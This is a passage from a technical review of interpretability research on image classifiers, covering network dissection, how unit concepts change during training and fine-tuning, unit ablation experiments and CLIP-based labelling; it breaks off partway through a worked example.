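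Bau and colleagues wanted to keep the benefits of batch normalization without losing interpretable units. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) proposes a replacement that, unlike batch normalization, whitens a layer, then rotates it so that chosen axes line up with chosen concepts. Any rotation leaves the layer whitened, so the method can choose one that makes units interpretable. It updates the rotation only once every 20 batches, which adds little computation to training. However, researchers have to choose the concepts in advance, so the units show that a network can accommodate those concepts but not which concepts it would have learned by itself.

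### Wider layers

The MIT group also tested whether a layer with more units detects more concepts. They increased conv5 from 256 to 768 units and trained the network on Places365. Its accuracy was 0.5% lower than the standard AlexNet's, but it had many more detectors, both unique and in total. In another version, they also tripled the width of conv2, conv3 and conv4. All its convolutional layers had more unique detectors, and its accuracy was about 0.5% higher than the standard network's.

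Width was not the only change, though. The group also removed AlexNet's fully connected layers. In their place, the network averages each unit's activation map into one number and computes the score of scene *s* directly from these averages:

$$\text{score}_s=\sum_{k=1}^{768}v_{sk}\,\bar a_k$$

Here *ā<sub>k</sub>* is the average activation of unit *k*, and *v<sub>sk</sub>* is a learned weight. The new network has 280,320 weights between conv5 and the 365 scene scores, compared with about 56 million in the standard AlexNet.

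Removing the fully connected layers could increase the number of detectors even without extra units. These layers can combine conv5's outputs in complicated ways before the network chooses a scene. Without them, conv5 has to provide features that identify a scene when simply added together, and detectors for beds, lamps and other objects would suit that purpose. Removing these layers also removed the baseline's dropout. A version with 256 units and no fully connected layers would have separated the effect of width from these other changes, but neither paper reports one.

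Widening conv5 further, to 1,024 and then 2,048 units, did not significantly increase the number of unique detectors. Bau and colleagues suggest this may be because AlexNet has a limited ability to separate concepts, or because only a limited number of separate concepts help it classify scenes.

The way of counting could also produce a plateau. The simple model used earlier to compare architectures, with its 200 possible concepts, gives these totals:

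| Units in the layer | Detectors | Unique detectors |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 128 | 95 |
| 768 | 384 | 171 |
| 1,024 | 512 | 185 |
| 2,048 | 1,024 | 199 |

Tripling the layer from 256 units raises the unique count by 80%, but going from 768 to 2,048 raises it by only 16%. New units still become detectors at the same rate, but most repeat concepts the layer already matches. The limit of 200 could reflect what helps with the task, as in the group's second explanation, or just which useful concepts Broden labels. If the total number of detectors kept rising while the unique count stayed level, the extra units would be duplicates, but if the total stopped rising too, they would match nothing in Broden.

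Later evidence suggests that widening a network does little to make its average unit easier to interpret. In a 2023 study with human participants, Zimmermann and colleagues tested both ResNet-50 and a wider version of it, and found no practically relevant difference in how interpretable their units were. This is compatible with the AlexNet result, because a wider layer can cover more concepts even if its units are no easier to interpret on average.

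### What a modern repeat would need

The dropout and batch normalization experiments isolate causes better than a survey does, but the MIT group apparently trained only one network for each variant. If the batch-normalized network is compared with the baseline and the three repeats, it would have the fewest detectors of the five one time in five even if batch normalization had no effect. A count far below the range of the repeats is stronger evidence than this ranking alone, but one network isn't enough to measure how much results vary under batch normalization. With five networks in each group, all five batch-normalized networks would rank below all five baselines by chance only once in 252 tries.

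A new study should train several networks for every combination of changes, because the changes' effects may depend on one another. For example, Ioffe and Szegedy found that batch normalization reduces the need for dropout. Batch normalization also speeds up training, so comparing networks after the same number of steps differs from comparing them at the same accuracy. Both comparisons would be useful, since the length of training can affect the number of detectors.

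The study would also need to include more recent architectures. Many transformers use layer normalization, which computes the mean and variance across a layer's units for one example, rather than for one unit across a batch as batch normalization does. The result for batch normalization may therefore not apply to these models.

The researchers should publish the full distribution of IoU scores along with the counts, and repeat the counts after random rotations. The automatic score that Zimmermann and colleagues developed in 2024 could make it practical to measure the interpretability of units that match nothing in Broden across dozens of retrained networks.

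## Following units through training and fine-tuning

To see how units come to match concepts, the MIT group saved copies of the baseline AlexNet, called checkpoints, throughout its training on Places205 and scored conv5 in each one. It then did the same for networks trained on one dataset as they were fine-tuned on another.

### When detectors appear

Object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 iterations, about 3% of the way through the baseline's 300,000-iteration training. Each iteration processes 256 images, so by then the network had seen about 2.56 million images, slightly more than one pass through Places205.

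The group kept training far beyond that point. Bau and colleagues plotted the number of detectors up to 2.4 million iterations. Zhou and colleagues extended the plot to 3 million, about 320 passes through the data, and added the network's accuracy on validation images. Both papers discuss only the start of the curve, and neither relates the later counts to accuracy.

The figure of 10,000 iterations also depends on the IoU cut-off. A unit's overlap with beds may grow steadily from the first iteration, but the unit is counted only when its score passes 0.04. A stricter cut-off would give a higher figure.

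Single units varied a good deal. Unit 138 matched "mountain snowy" by iteration 2,446, about a quarter of the way through the first pass. This is a scene label, so the early match is consistent with objects and parts appearing later. Units 74 and 108 both matched roads at first, but unit 74 later matched cars and unit 108 matched airplanes. Cars stand on roads and airplanes on runways, so these units may have responded first to the surroundings and then to the object.

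### Whether units start as texture detectors

The MIT group found no evidence that conv5 units become texture or material detectors before they become object or part detectors during training, even though early layers match textures and later layers match objects. The change from roads to cars fits this finding, because Broden counts both as objects.

Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Concept-Monitor*, reached the opposite conclusion for a ResNet-18. They trained it for 40 passes on 365,000 images from Places365 and labelled its units with CLIP-Dissect, using Broden's images and concepts. After one pass, the units in the last group of layers responded to lines, patterns and textures. Unit 168, for example, matched "zigzagged". No unit in this group counted as an object or scene unit until later in training.

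Timing does not explain the conflict, because Khan and colleagues' first two checkpoints, at about 1,400 and 15,700 iterations, fall on either side of the point at which object detectors appeared in AlexNet. The labelling method does not fully explain it either, because Khan and colleagues report the same general trend with network dissection. The architectures and training schedules also differ, and no experiment has varied them one at a time.

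Part of the evidence from ResNet-18 is weaker than it looks. Khan and colleagues place each unit *n* on a map of word meanings, at

$$u_n=\sum_i\lambda_i\,f(w_i),\qquad \lambda_i=\frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

where *f*(*w<sub>i</sub>*) is the vector that CLIP assigns to the word *w<sub>i</sub>*, *s<sub>i</sub>* is the unit's similarity to that concept, and *T* = 0.01 controls how strongly the best matches dominate. Early in training, all units lay close together near the word "texture". But if a unit matches nothing well, its similarities are nearly equal, and the formula puts it near the average of all the words. A tight cluster could therefore consist largely of units with no clear concept. The absence of object and scene units from the counts is better evidence, because those counts include only units whose similarity passes a threshold.

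The history of a unit can also depend on the labelling method. At the end of training, CLIP-Dissect still gave unit 373 a texture label, while network dissection had come to label it as a scene, "amphitheatre".

The share of object units in a layer can rise because texture units turn into object units, or because units that matched nothing start to match objects. A count for the whole layer cannot distinguish these cases. To do that, researchers would have to record each unit's label and score at every checkpoint, then count how many object detectors had earlier passed the cut-off for a texture.

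Both groups agree that units change a lot early on. In the ResNet-18, units spread out over the map in the first part of training and then mostly stayed near their concepts. Units 114 and 168 each kept their concept for roughly the last 30 passes.

Concepts can still become easier to separate after that. *FastCAV* (2025) tracks concept activation vectors, which are directions that separate images with a concept from images without it, as a ResNet-50 trains on ImageNet. Their average accuracy rose during training, and it rose sharply each time the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight changes, fell by a factor of ten. These directions combine many units, so the increases may not appear in the labels of single units.

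### Which changes matter for classification

A unit's label can change without affecting the network's answers. Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training*, tested which changes do affect them in a VGG-16, an InceptionV3 (a later relative of GoogLeNet) and a ConvNeXt, all trained on ImageNet.

Their method describes a unit by the ten images that activate it most, without using a list of concepts. It places units that respond to similar images near each other, even if the units come from different networks or checkpoints. To check these groupings, the researchers showed 260 people sets of six units, usually five from one group and one chosen at random, and asked which belonged together. The AUC was 0.90 for units from one finished network and 0.86 for units from different networks and checkpoints.

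To measure how much a change in unit *n* matters for a class *c*, they compute, for each image *x* of that class,

$$S(x)=\nabla h_c\big(Z(x)\big)\cdot\Delta Z_n(x)$$

Here *Z*(*x*) holds the layer's activations at the earlier checkpoint, *h<sub>c</sub>* turns them into the network's score for the class, and Δ*Z<sub>n</sub>*(*x*) is the change in the unit's activation map between the two checkpoints. A positive *S* means that a small step in the direction of the change raises the class score. The importance of the change is the share of the class's images for which *S* is positive. One VGG-16 unit changed from detecting orange circles to detecting hands, with an importance of 0.92 for the class "bow tie". Over 70% of the bow tie photographs show a person wearing a bow tie.

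Park and colleagues then undid some of the changes by replacing a quarter of a layer's activation maps in the later network with those from the earlier checkpoint, and measured accuracy on 100 randomly chosen classes. Accuracy fell most when they reverted the units with the most important changes, and sometimes rose when they reverted the quarter with the least important changes.

This shows that the measure picks out changes the network depends on, but some of them may not be changes in which concept a unit detects. If a unit kept responding to hands but doubled its values, its activation map would also change, and restoring the old map could lower accuracy just as much.

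Some units appear to become more specialised over time. An InceptionV3 unit important for goldfinches responded first to dark backgrounds, then to circles with a dark eye, and finally to heads with a dark eye. This is closer to the progression in the ResNet-18 than to the MIT group's result, but it is a selected example.

### Training under other conditions

Following units can reveal a failing training run. Park and colleagues measured how widely a network's units spread over their map, using differential entropy, which is higher when positions vary more. In a well-trained VGG-16, entropy rose from 1.10 at the first checkpoint to 1.90 at epoch 5 and 2.09 at epoch 207, so about 80% of the increase came by epoch 5. With a learning rate five times too high, entropy fell from 1.89 to −1.80 between epochs 3 and 13. Almost all units in the last convolutional layer then responded mainly to backgrounds,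 and 40 more epochs did not restore the variety. An InceptionV3 with too high a learning rate kept more of its variety when its accuracy fell, and it recovered.

Park and colleagues also removed dropout from a VGG-16 to make it overfit, or fit the training images much better than new ones. As its training accuracy rose from about 50% to 75%, its units moved 39% less on the map than those of the well-trained network. They describe this as slower evolution of concepts. But the overfitted network gained accuracy quickly, so its units may have moved less partly because they had less time.

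Khan and colleagues tried to encourage variety directly by adding a training penalty that applied when no unit was close to a concept. In the ResNet-18, the number of interpretable units rose from about 106 to 148, and accuracy rose from 47.5% to 48.3%. In a ResNet-50, the number of interpretable units fell from about 544 to 361, and accuracy rose by 0.2 points, less than the variation between runs. A layer can therefore cover its concepts more evenly while fewer of its units match any of them well.

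Adversarial training uses images that a program has slightly altered to cause errors, so that the network learns to resist such changes. Two ResNet-18s were trained on CIFAR-10, one ordinarily and one adversarially. They had similar kinds of units at first but diverged after epoch 5. At the end, the adversarially trained network had 30 units for colours and one for dogs, while the ordinary network had two for colours and 15 for dogs. Small alterations easily disturb fine detail but hardly affect a large patch of colour, which may be why the adversarially trained network continued to rely on colours.

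### Fine-tuning between ImageNet and Places

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing network on a new task. It usually needs less data and time than starting from random weights, because the network can reuse what it has learned. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned one AlexNet from ImageNet to Places365 and another from Places365 to ImageNet, dissecting conv5 during the fine-tuning. Both networks reached almost the same accuracy as networks trained from scratch, and reached it sooner.

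The number of unique object detectors fell at first and then kept rising in the network fine-tuned on Places, while it declined slowly in the one fine-tuned on ImageNet. These eventual trends are what one would expect, since finished networks trained on Places match more objects than those trained on ImageNet. Duplication may explain some of the decline, because several units in the network fine-tuned on ImageNet became dog detectors, which together count as one unique detector.

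About half of the 256 units kept their concept, 139 (54%) after fine-tuning on Places and 135 (53%) after fine-tuning on ImageNet. Zhou and colleagues grouped the 117 units that changed concept during fine-tuning on Places by what their old and new concepts had in common.

| What the two concepts share | Units | Share of changed units |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 47 | 40% |
| Texture | 31 | 26% |
| Colour | 18 | 15% |
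| Type of object | 13 | 11% |
| No clear pattern | 8 | 7% |

Two units that had matched dogs came to match horses and cows, which appear in many Places scenes, such as pastures and corrals. Unit 15 first matched white dogs, then "white", then the texture "crystalline", and finally waterfalls. When fine-tuning went in the other direction, unit 132 changed from hair to dogs early on.

These examples suggest that fine-tuning adapts existing filters instead of replacing them. A filter that responds to pale, uneven surfaces could help detect both white fur and falling water, and fine-tuning would only need to change it slightly.

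The table supports this idea less strongly than it seems to. A dog and a horse share a shape, a type of object and often a colour, so the categories overlap, and the paper gives no rule for choosing between them. With four kinds of resemblance to look for, people might find one in many random pairs of concepts. In a fair test, raters would judge a mix of real and random pairs without knowing which were which.

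The unchanged and changed units add up to all 256, so the comparison seems to include units whose best IoU was below 0.04. A change of label means little for a unit that never matched any concept well.

### What a changed label can mean

A unit's label can change because the unit now responds to different things, or because two concepts had almost equal scores and swapped ranks.

In a hypothetical example, dogs and waterfalls each cover 2% of the pixels, and a unit is active on 0.5%. Its IoU is 0.060 for dogs and 0.055 for waterfalls, so 28.3% of its active area lies on dogs and 26.1% on waterfalls. If only 1.2% of the active area moves from dogs to waterfalls, the unit's label changes from "dog" to "waterfall", even though the unit has hardly changed.

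Unit 15's history fits both explanations. Its response to white, uneven surfaces could have stayed much the same, with small changes shifting the top-scoring label between "white", "crystalline" and "waterfall". The changes from dogs to horses and cows are also ambiguous, since a unit that responds to four-legged animals overlaps with all three.

The simplest control is to report the scores of the old and new concepts at every checkpoint. If the unit has really changed, the old concept's score falls well below the new one's, whereas the two stay close throughout if only the label has switched.

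Another control compares the unit with its earlier self and needs no labels. *Neural Supervised Domain Adaptation by Augmenting Pre-trained Models with Random Units* (2021) does this for text models, by correlating each unit's activations before and after fine-tuning. For an image network, the correlation would run over all positions in the same set of images:

$$r_k=\frac{\text{Cov}(a_k^{\text{before}},\,a_k^{\text{after}})}{\sigma_k^{\text{before}}\,\sigma_k^{\text{after}}}$$

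A value near 1 together with a new label would suggest a swap. But this correlation uses every activation, while network dissection uses only the highest 0.5%, so researchers should also compute the IoU between the unit's active regions before and after fine-tuning. If the IoU is close to 1, the unit is active in almost the same places, whatever its label.

Neither measure shows how many labels would have changed without a new dataset. To estimate this, researchers could continue training the ImageNet network on ImageNet for the same number of iterations and count the labels that change. They could also score one unchanged network on different samples of Broden images, similar to the stability tests by Yan and colleagues. If 10% of labels changed in that test, noise could account for a similar share of the changes during fine-tuning. The MIT group reports neither baseline, so the 46% of units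 with new labels is best read as an upper estimate of the share whose concept really changed.

Khan and colleagues' map handles close scores better than a single label does. If two similarities differ by 0.005 and *T* is 0.01, the higher-scoring concept gets only about 1.6 times the weight of the other. If the two concepts then swap ranks, the unit moves a short distance on the map, whereas a single label would change to a different word.

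### Fine-tuning in later networks

Khan and colleagues also followed an ImageNet-trained ResNet-34 as it learned to grade eye disease from photographs of the retina. The share of units that detected objects and scenes fell, while the shares for textures and materials stayed the same or rose. By epoch 29, most of the interpretable units were texture detectors. This makes sense for a task that depends on small dots and patterns rather than objects. However, the labels come from Broden's everyday photographs, so they describe how the units respond to fabric or gravel, for example, but not what they detect in a retina.

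*Explainable Concept Generation through Vision-Language Preference Learning* (2024) fine-tuned a GoogLeNet on 100 generated pictures of tigers, based on the concepts "orange black and white" and "orange and black". A step towards either concept raised the tiger score for 66% of tiger images before fine-tuning and 100% afterwards, and "whiskers" appeared as a new concept. The increases are unsurprising, because the researchers had chosen the training pictures to show these colours.

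A network can also adapt to a new task with almost no change in its concepts. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied a CLIP vision transformer before and after adaptation to 11 datasets. The adaptation method, MaPLe, keeps the original weights fixed and learns a few extra inputs. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find 49,152 directions in one layer, then compared which directions were most active for each class.

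The table shows three of the datasets, with average numbers of features per class. Accuracy is for the classes used in adaptation.

| Dataset | Highly active before and after | Newly active | No longer active | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 56.3% | 88.1% |
| Textures | 8.85 | 1.68 | 0.32 | 53.1% | 75.2% |
| Satellite images | 6.90 | 4.10 | 0.50 | 42.6% | 73.1% |

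For flowers, accuracy rose by almost 32 points while the leading features stayed practically the same. Lim and colleagues conclude that adaptation mostly connects existing concepts to the right classes. The main exception is the satellite image dataset EuroSAT, perhaps because its images differ most from ordinary photographs.

These results are compatible with the AlexNet experiments, where about half of the labels changed. Fine-tuning changed AlexNet's filters, whereas MaPLe leaves CLIP's weights unchanged. Lim and colleagues also trained their autoencoder only on the original network, so it could miss features that adaptation created. Their method does avoid one problem with labels, because it compares a feature's activity before and after adaptation rather than the words that describe it.

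## Removing labelled units from a classifier

A unit can match a concept closely even if later layers do not use the unit's output. Freiesleben therefore sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must be active when the concept is present, and removing or altering the part must change the role the concept plays in the network's predictions. Network dissection tests only the first condition.

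In 2020, Bau and colleagues published an experiment on removing labelled units from a classifier. They ablated chosen units, which means they forced those units to output zero for every image. They left all the other weights unchanged, because retraining could have let other units compensate for the removed ones.

### The ski-resort units

The group tested the 512 units in conv5_3, the last convolutional layer of the VGG-16 trained on Places365. For each scene class, they removed one unit at a time and measured how well the network could still tell that class from all the others. They used balanced accuracy, for which random guessing gives 50%.

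The four units that mattered most for "ski resort" matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. The group then removed units in sets:

| Units removed | Balanced accuracy for "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing 20 units, or 4% of the layer, left the network barely able to recognise ski resorts. When only those 20 units were kept, the network retained most of its ability to recognise ski resorts but failed at almost everything else. Results were similar for the other classes. On average, removing a class's top 20 units reduced balanced accuracy for that class to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points.

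Some of the 512 units will seem important only because of the particular images tested. To reduce this risk, Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training images and used separate validation images to measure the effect of removing them. The validation set has only 100 photographs per class, so the balanced accuracy for one class has a standard error of roughly two points. The 3.7-point drop for "ski resort" after removing the other 492 units is therefore uncertain, but the averages over 365 classes are much more reliable.

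Removing the 20 units lowered overall accuracy by 0.7 points, and more than half of that loss must come from classes other than ski resorts, perhaps ones that also contain snow or mountains. Ski resorts make up 0.27% of the validation images, so misclassifying all of them would lower overall accuracy by only 0.27 points.

Bau and colleagues also examined how adversarial attacks changed the activity of the important units. When an attack made the network classify a ski resort as a bedroom, activity fell in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees and rose in the units for beds, heads and sofas. Over 1,000 attacked images, the units whose activity changed most were those most important to the original class and the false one. This supports the ranking, although an attack would naturally work through the units with the most influence on a class. The attacks also show that a bed unit can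 be strongly active in a picture without a bed.

### Do selective units matter?

Two years earlier, Morcos and colleagues had cast doubt on the importance of selective units. They removed units one at a time and compared the damage with each unit's class selectivity, an index based on its average activations. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between damage and selectivity was 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Nearly all of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective units did no more harm than removing unselective ones.

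Morcos and colleagues also found that heavy dependence on single units can be a sign that a network will do poorly on new images. Networks that had memorised randomly assigned labels lost accuracy faster as units were removed than networks trained on true labels. Among 200 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the five that did best on new images withstood removal better than the five that did worst. The researchers concluded that highly selective units may harm a network, and that studying such units to understand networks may be misleading.

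Zhou and colleagues replied later in 2018 that overall performance is the wrong place to look for the effect of a specialised unit. If *d<sub>c</sub>* is the accuracy that class *c* loses, and every class has the same number of test images, then

$$\text{overall drop}=\frac{1}{365}\sum_{c=1}^{365}d_c$$

Removing one unit can sharply lower accuracy on a few classes while barely changing overall accuracy, because a 50-point loss in one class lowers the overall figure by only 0.14 points. In an AlexNet trained on Places, removing conv5 unit 115, which responds to beds, lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on "youth hostel" and 15 points on "bedroom". Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points and also reduced it on "fountain" and "hot spring".

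Removing a single conv5 unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points for more than half of the units, but never lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point. Zhou and colleagues also removed several units in succession, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. On average, accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points after five removals and more than 40 after ten. Removing randomly chosen units made almost no difference.

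Reporting the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage somewhat, because some class will do badly by chance. Suppose that removing a unit changes whether the network is right on 3% of the images, with gains and losses equally likely. With 200 images per class, as in this study, the net change for a class has a standard deviation of 1.2 points, and the worst class would typically lose about 3.6 points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain most of the losses above 10 points.

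Zhou and colleagues supported this with a control experiment in which they rotated the layer's axes at random, set one of the new axes to zero and reversed the rotation. Removing a random direction in this way reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class less than removing a unit did, both in AlexNet's conv5 and in the last group of layers of a ResNet-18. Chance inflates the figures for units and random directions in the same way, since both come from the worst of many classes.

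The two groups' results are compatible. Zhou and colleagues also found that selective units matter little for overall accuracy, but a unit's class selectivity predicted well how much removing it reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class.

Ablation can show that a trained classifier depends on its selective units, but the classifier might have learned the task without them if it had been trained differently. *Selectivity considered harmful* describes networks trained to be less class-selective. In one case, average selectivity fell from 0.22 to about 0.003 before accuracy dropped much. The study also found that the selectivity networks learn naturally can limit their performance.

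### Importance and IoU

Bau and colleagues then asked why some units match concepts better than others. For each unit, they counted the classes for which it was among the four most important units. With 365 classes and 512 units, the average is just under three classes per unit. Units important to many classes had higher IoU scores than units important to one class or none.

This makes sense if a unit that detects a common object helps to classify several scenes. Trees, for example, help to identify ski resorts, parks and forest paths. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) likewise found that some units mattered to most classes, some mattered to particular classes, and some did not matter at all.

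A good bed detector need not be selective for any one class of scene, which limits what we can conclude about network dissection from the results of Morcos and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues (2018) found that class selectivity predicted the damage to the worst-affected class better than IoU did. They took this to mean that units aligned with concepts spread their contribution over many classes.

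But the link between importance and IoU may come from how common the objects are. Common objects appear in many kinds of scene, so their units have more chances to be useful. The segmentation network that supplied the 2020 labels probably also marks common objects more accurately, which would raise those units' IoU. Comparing units for objects that are equally common and equally well segmented would help to test this.

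Zhou and colleagues came closer to testing whether a label predicts what a unit does. They trained five AlexNets from different starting weights and, for each conv5 unit, found the class whose accuracy fell most when the unit was removed. Using the units of three networks, they trained a simple classifier to predict this class from a unit's IoU scores with all the concepts. On the 512 units of the other two networks, it was right 38.67% of the time. Predictions from class correlation and class selectivity were right 38.28% and 38.08% of the time, which is only two and three fewer units.

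IoU scores are evidently as informative about a unit's main class as measures computed from the classes themselves. Random guessing among 365 classes, which would be right 0.27% of the time, is a weak baseline. If a few classes are the worst affected for many units, always guessing the most common one would do much better, but the paper doesn't report how well.

*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (Shu, 2026) also found that a unit's spatial preference can predict its importance. Shu reconstructed an image from each unit's activity for one photograph of a Birman cat, then ranked the units by how much of the reconstruction's energy lay on the tail. When he removed 70% of the units, the network gave other Birman photographs an average probability of 0.61 if he started with the highest-ranked units, 0.83 if he removed units in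 random order and 0.88 if he started with the lowest-ranked. He tested only one breed and one region, so we can't tell whether units for the face would have mattered more.

### Unnatural values and spare copies

Setting a unit to zero might do damage just because later layers don't normally receive that value. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability methods, warns that zero ablation can cause artificial disruptions. It describes replacing the unit's values with those it had on another input as one alternative.

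In networks with ReLU, zero is often a natural value for a removed unit, because for many units it means that their pattern is absent. Morcos and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that replacing units with their average activation was significantly more damaging than setting them to zero. For a snow unit, the average would mean a little snow in every picture, which may be less natural than none. Setting units to zero could still disrupt a network when 20 or 492 of them are removed at once.

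Removing a single unit makes it look less important than it is if another unit can do the same job. For example, a network might have two interchangeable snow units, with an accuracy for "ski resort" of 80% with either or both and 50% with neither. Removing one unit doesn't change the accuracy, so a ranking based on single removals would put both at the bottom.

The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, avoids this by averaging a unit's contribution over different combinations of the other units. For a set *N* of *n* units, let *v*(*S*) be the accuracy when only the units in *S* are present. The value of unit *i* is

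$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

In the example, the first snow unit to join the network adds 30 points and the second adds nothing. Each has an equal chance of being first, so each gets 15 points.

In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025), Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues estimated these values for a small classifier of handwritten digits with 200 hidden units. Removing the 40 most valuable units reduced accuracy to chance when training had penalised large weights, but only to 50% when it had not. How much a network depends on a few units therefore varies with its training. The 2018 dropout experiment also supports this. Dropout in conv5 greatly reduced the damage from removing any one conv5 unit, but increased the damage from removing conv4 units.

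The ski-resort ranking was based on removing units one at a time, so it could have missed important units that other units duplicate. But the top 20 units accounted for nearly all of the network's ability to recognise the class, so few such units can be among the other 492.

### Groups of units in later work

Later studies also find that removing a well-chosen group does far more damage than removing one component. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), removing a single feature found by a sparse autoencoder never changed an aircraft classifier's prediction. Across eight features, removing one lowered the score for the correct class by 0.098 on average, but the probability of that class fell by less than 0.001. This suggests that the classifier's predictions on these images were already almost certain, so removing one feature was unlikely to change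 them.

*Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) removed whole circuits, sets of connected units linked to a concept, from three vision transformers. Removing them lowered accuracy by an average of 33.85 points, compared with 0.81 points for the same number of randomly chosen units.

Measuring how units affect the output helps to find the right group. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each unit of a ResNet-50 raised or lowered the score of the predicted class. A strongly active unit can lower this score, which can't be seen from its activation map alone. They used a sparse autoencoder to find groups of units that contribute together, and ran the same procedure on activations for comparison.

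Melander and colleagues removed 2% of a layer's units and greatly reduced accuracy on the class "black widow" while leaving other classes largely unaffected. Across ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they could eliminate a class by removing fewer units when they chose units by their contribution to the class rather than by their activation. They chose the units and tested their removal on the same validation images, which may exaggerate the damage. The comparison between the two methods is more reliable because this applies to both. Network dissection labels units by their activations alone, so the unit that best matches a concept may not be the one that contributes most to a class.

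### Importance does not prove the label

Removing a unit shows whether the network uses it, but not whether its label is correct. If the "snow" unit actually responds to any large white surface, removing it would still harm the recognition of ski resorts, and the label would seem sensible.

Changing the image tests the label more directly. *LINE* (2026) used an image-editing model to remove the labelled object from photographs while keeping the rest of the scene. When the model removed the volcano or the steam train, the activation of the ResNet-50 unit with that label fell almost to zero. The editing model sometimes fails to remove the object or leaves artefacts, so a failed test may be due to a bad edit rather than a wrong label. The activation can also fall even if the label is wrong, because the edit may remove something else along with the object, such as the smoke around a steam train.

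Even a correct label on an important unit doesn't fully meet Freiesleben's second condition. Bau and colleagues chose the ski-resort units by how much removing them reduced accuracy on that class, and then found that their labels made sense. A stricter test would start from the labels, by predicting which classes the classifier would recognize less accurately without its "snow" units and then removing every unit with that label.

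Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 airplane units from a ResNet would probably reduce its ability to detect airplanes only slightly, because removing a single unit in the 2018 ablations reduced performance on a class by only about 8% on average. He does not discuss the 2020 ablations. Experiments that removed groups of units make his inference doubtful, because losses of a few points per unit added up to more than 40 points after ten units in AlexNet. But those units were chosen for the damage they did, and 37 units with the same label might include many that the network hardly uses. A scene classifier also has no output for "airplane", so researchers would have to measure the effect on classes such as "runway" and "hangar". They would also have to compare it with the effect of removing 37 other equally active units.

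## Describing units without a fixed concept list

Network dissection can label a unit with a concept only if someone has outlined examples of that concept. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) describes a unit that responds to splashes of water, which have no clear equivalent in network dissection's concept list. To add "splash" to Broden, annotators would have to outline splashes in at least ten images. They would also have to search the other images, because every splash they missed would count against the unit. The 2020 version has much the same limit, because its segmentation network also learned from human outlines.

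Later methods take their vocabulary from models trained on images and text, such as CLIP and captioning models. CLIP has one network that turns images into vectors and another that turns text into vectors, and the dot product of two such vectors measures how well the text fits the image. CLIP learned from captions of whole images, so nobody had to outline individual concepts in the images. Captioning models write descriptions of images.

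### Choosing a word with CLIP

The method in Oikarinen and Weng's *CLIP-Dissect* needs the network under study, a set of *N* images and a list of *M* words. The images need no labels, and the images and words can come from different sources. The usual word list is the 20,000 most common English words.

The first step is to compute CLIP's score for every pair of image and word. If *I<sub>i</sub>* is CLIP's vector for image *x<sub>i</sub>* and *T<sub>m</sub>* its vector for word *t<sub>m</sub>*, the scores form a matrix with the entries

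$$P_{im}=I_i\cdot T_m$$

The second step is to run the same images through the network and average each unit's activation map into one number per image. This gives unit *k* a vector *q<sub>k</sub>* of *N* numbers. In the third step, a similarity function compares *q<sub>k</sub>* with each column of *P*, and the word whose column is most similar becomes the unit's label.

The choice of function greatly affects accuracy. Oikarinen and Weng tested four on the final layer of a ResNet-50, where each unit's correct label is the name of its ImageNet class. Cosine similarity, which compares the directions of the two vectors, gave the right name for 15.9% of the units, and the best function did so for 95.0%. Oikarinen and Weng think cosine similarity gives too much weight to images that hardly activate the unit.

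The best function, SoftWPMI (soft weighted pointwise mutual information), looks for a word that fits the unit's top images better than it fits the top images of the layer's other units. It first turns CLIP's scores for each image into probabilities over the word list:

$$p(t_m\mid x_i)=\frac{e^{10P_{im}}}{\sum_{j}e^{10P_{ij}}}$$

Each image also has a weight *w<sub>ki</sub>* for unit *k*. The weight is 0.998 for the image that activates the unit most, falls steadily to 0.97 for the 100th, and is 0 for all the others. The fit between the unit and a word *t* is

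$$F_k(t)=\prod_i\big[1+w_{ki}\,(p(t\mid x_i)-1)\big]$$

An image with a weight of 0 contributes a factor of 1 and so has no effect, while an image with a weight close to 1 contributes roughly *p*(*t* | *x<sub>i</sub>*). If *C* is the set of units in the layer, the similarity is

$$\text{sim}(t,k)=\log F_k(t)-\log\Big(\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j\in C}F_j(t)\Big)$$

Here is an invented case with four images, two words and a layer of two units.

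| Image | CLIP score for "lamp" | CLIP score for "room" | *p*(lamp) | *p*(room) | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom with a lamp | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 9 | 6 |
| Desk lamp, close up | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 8 | 2 |
| Empty kitchen | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1 | 9 |
| Beach | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

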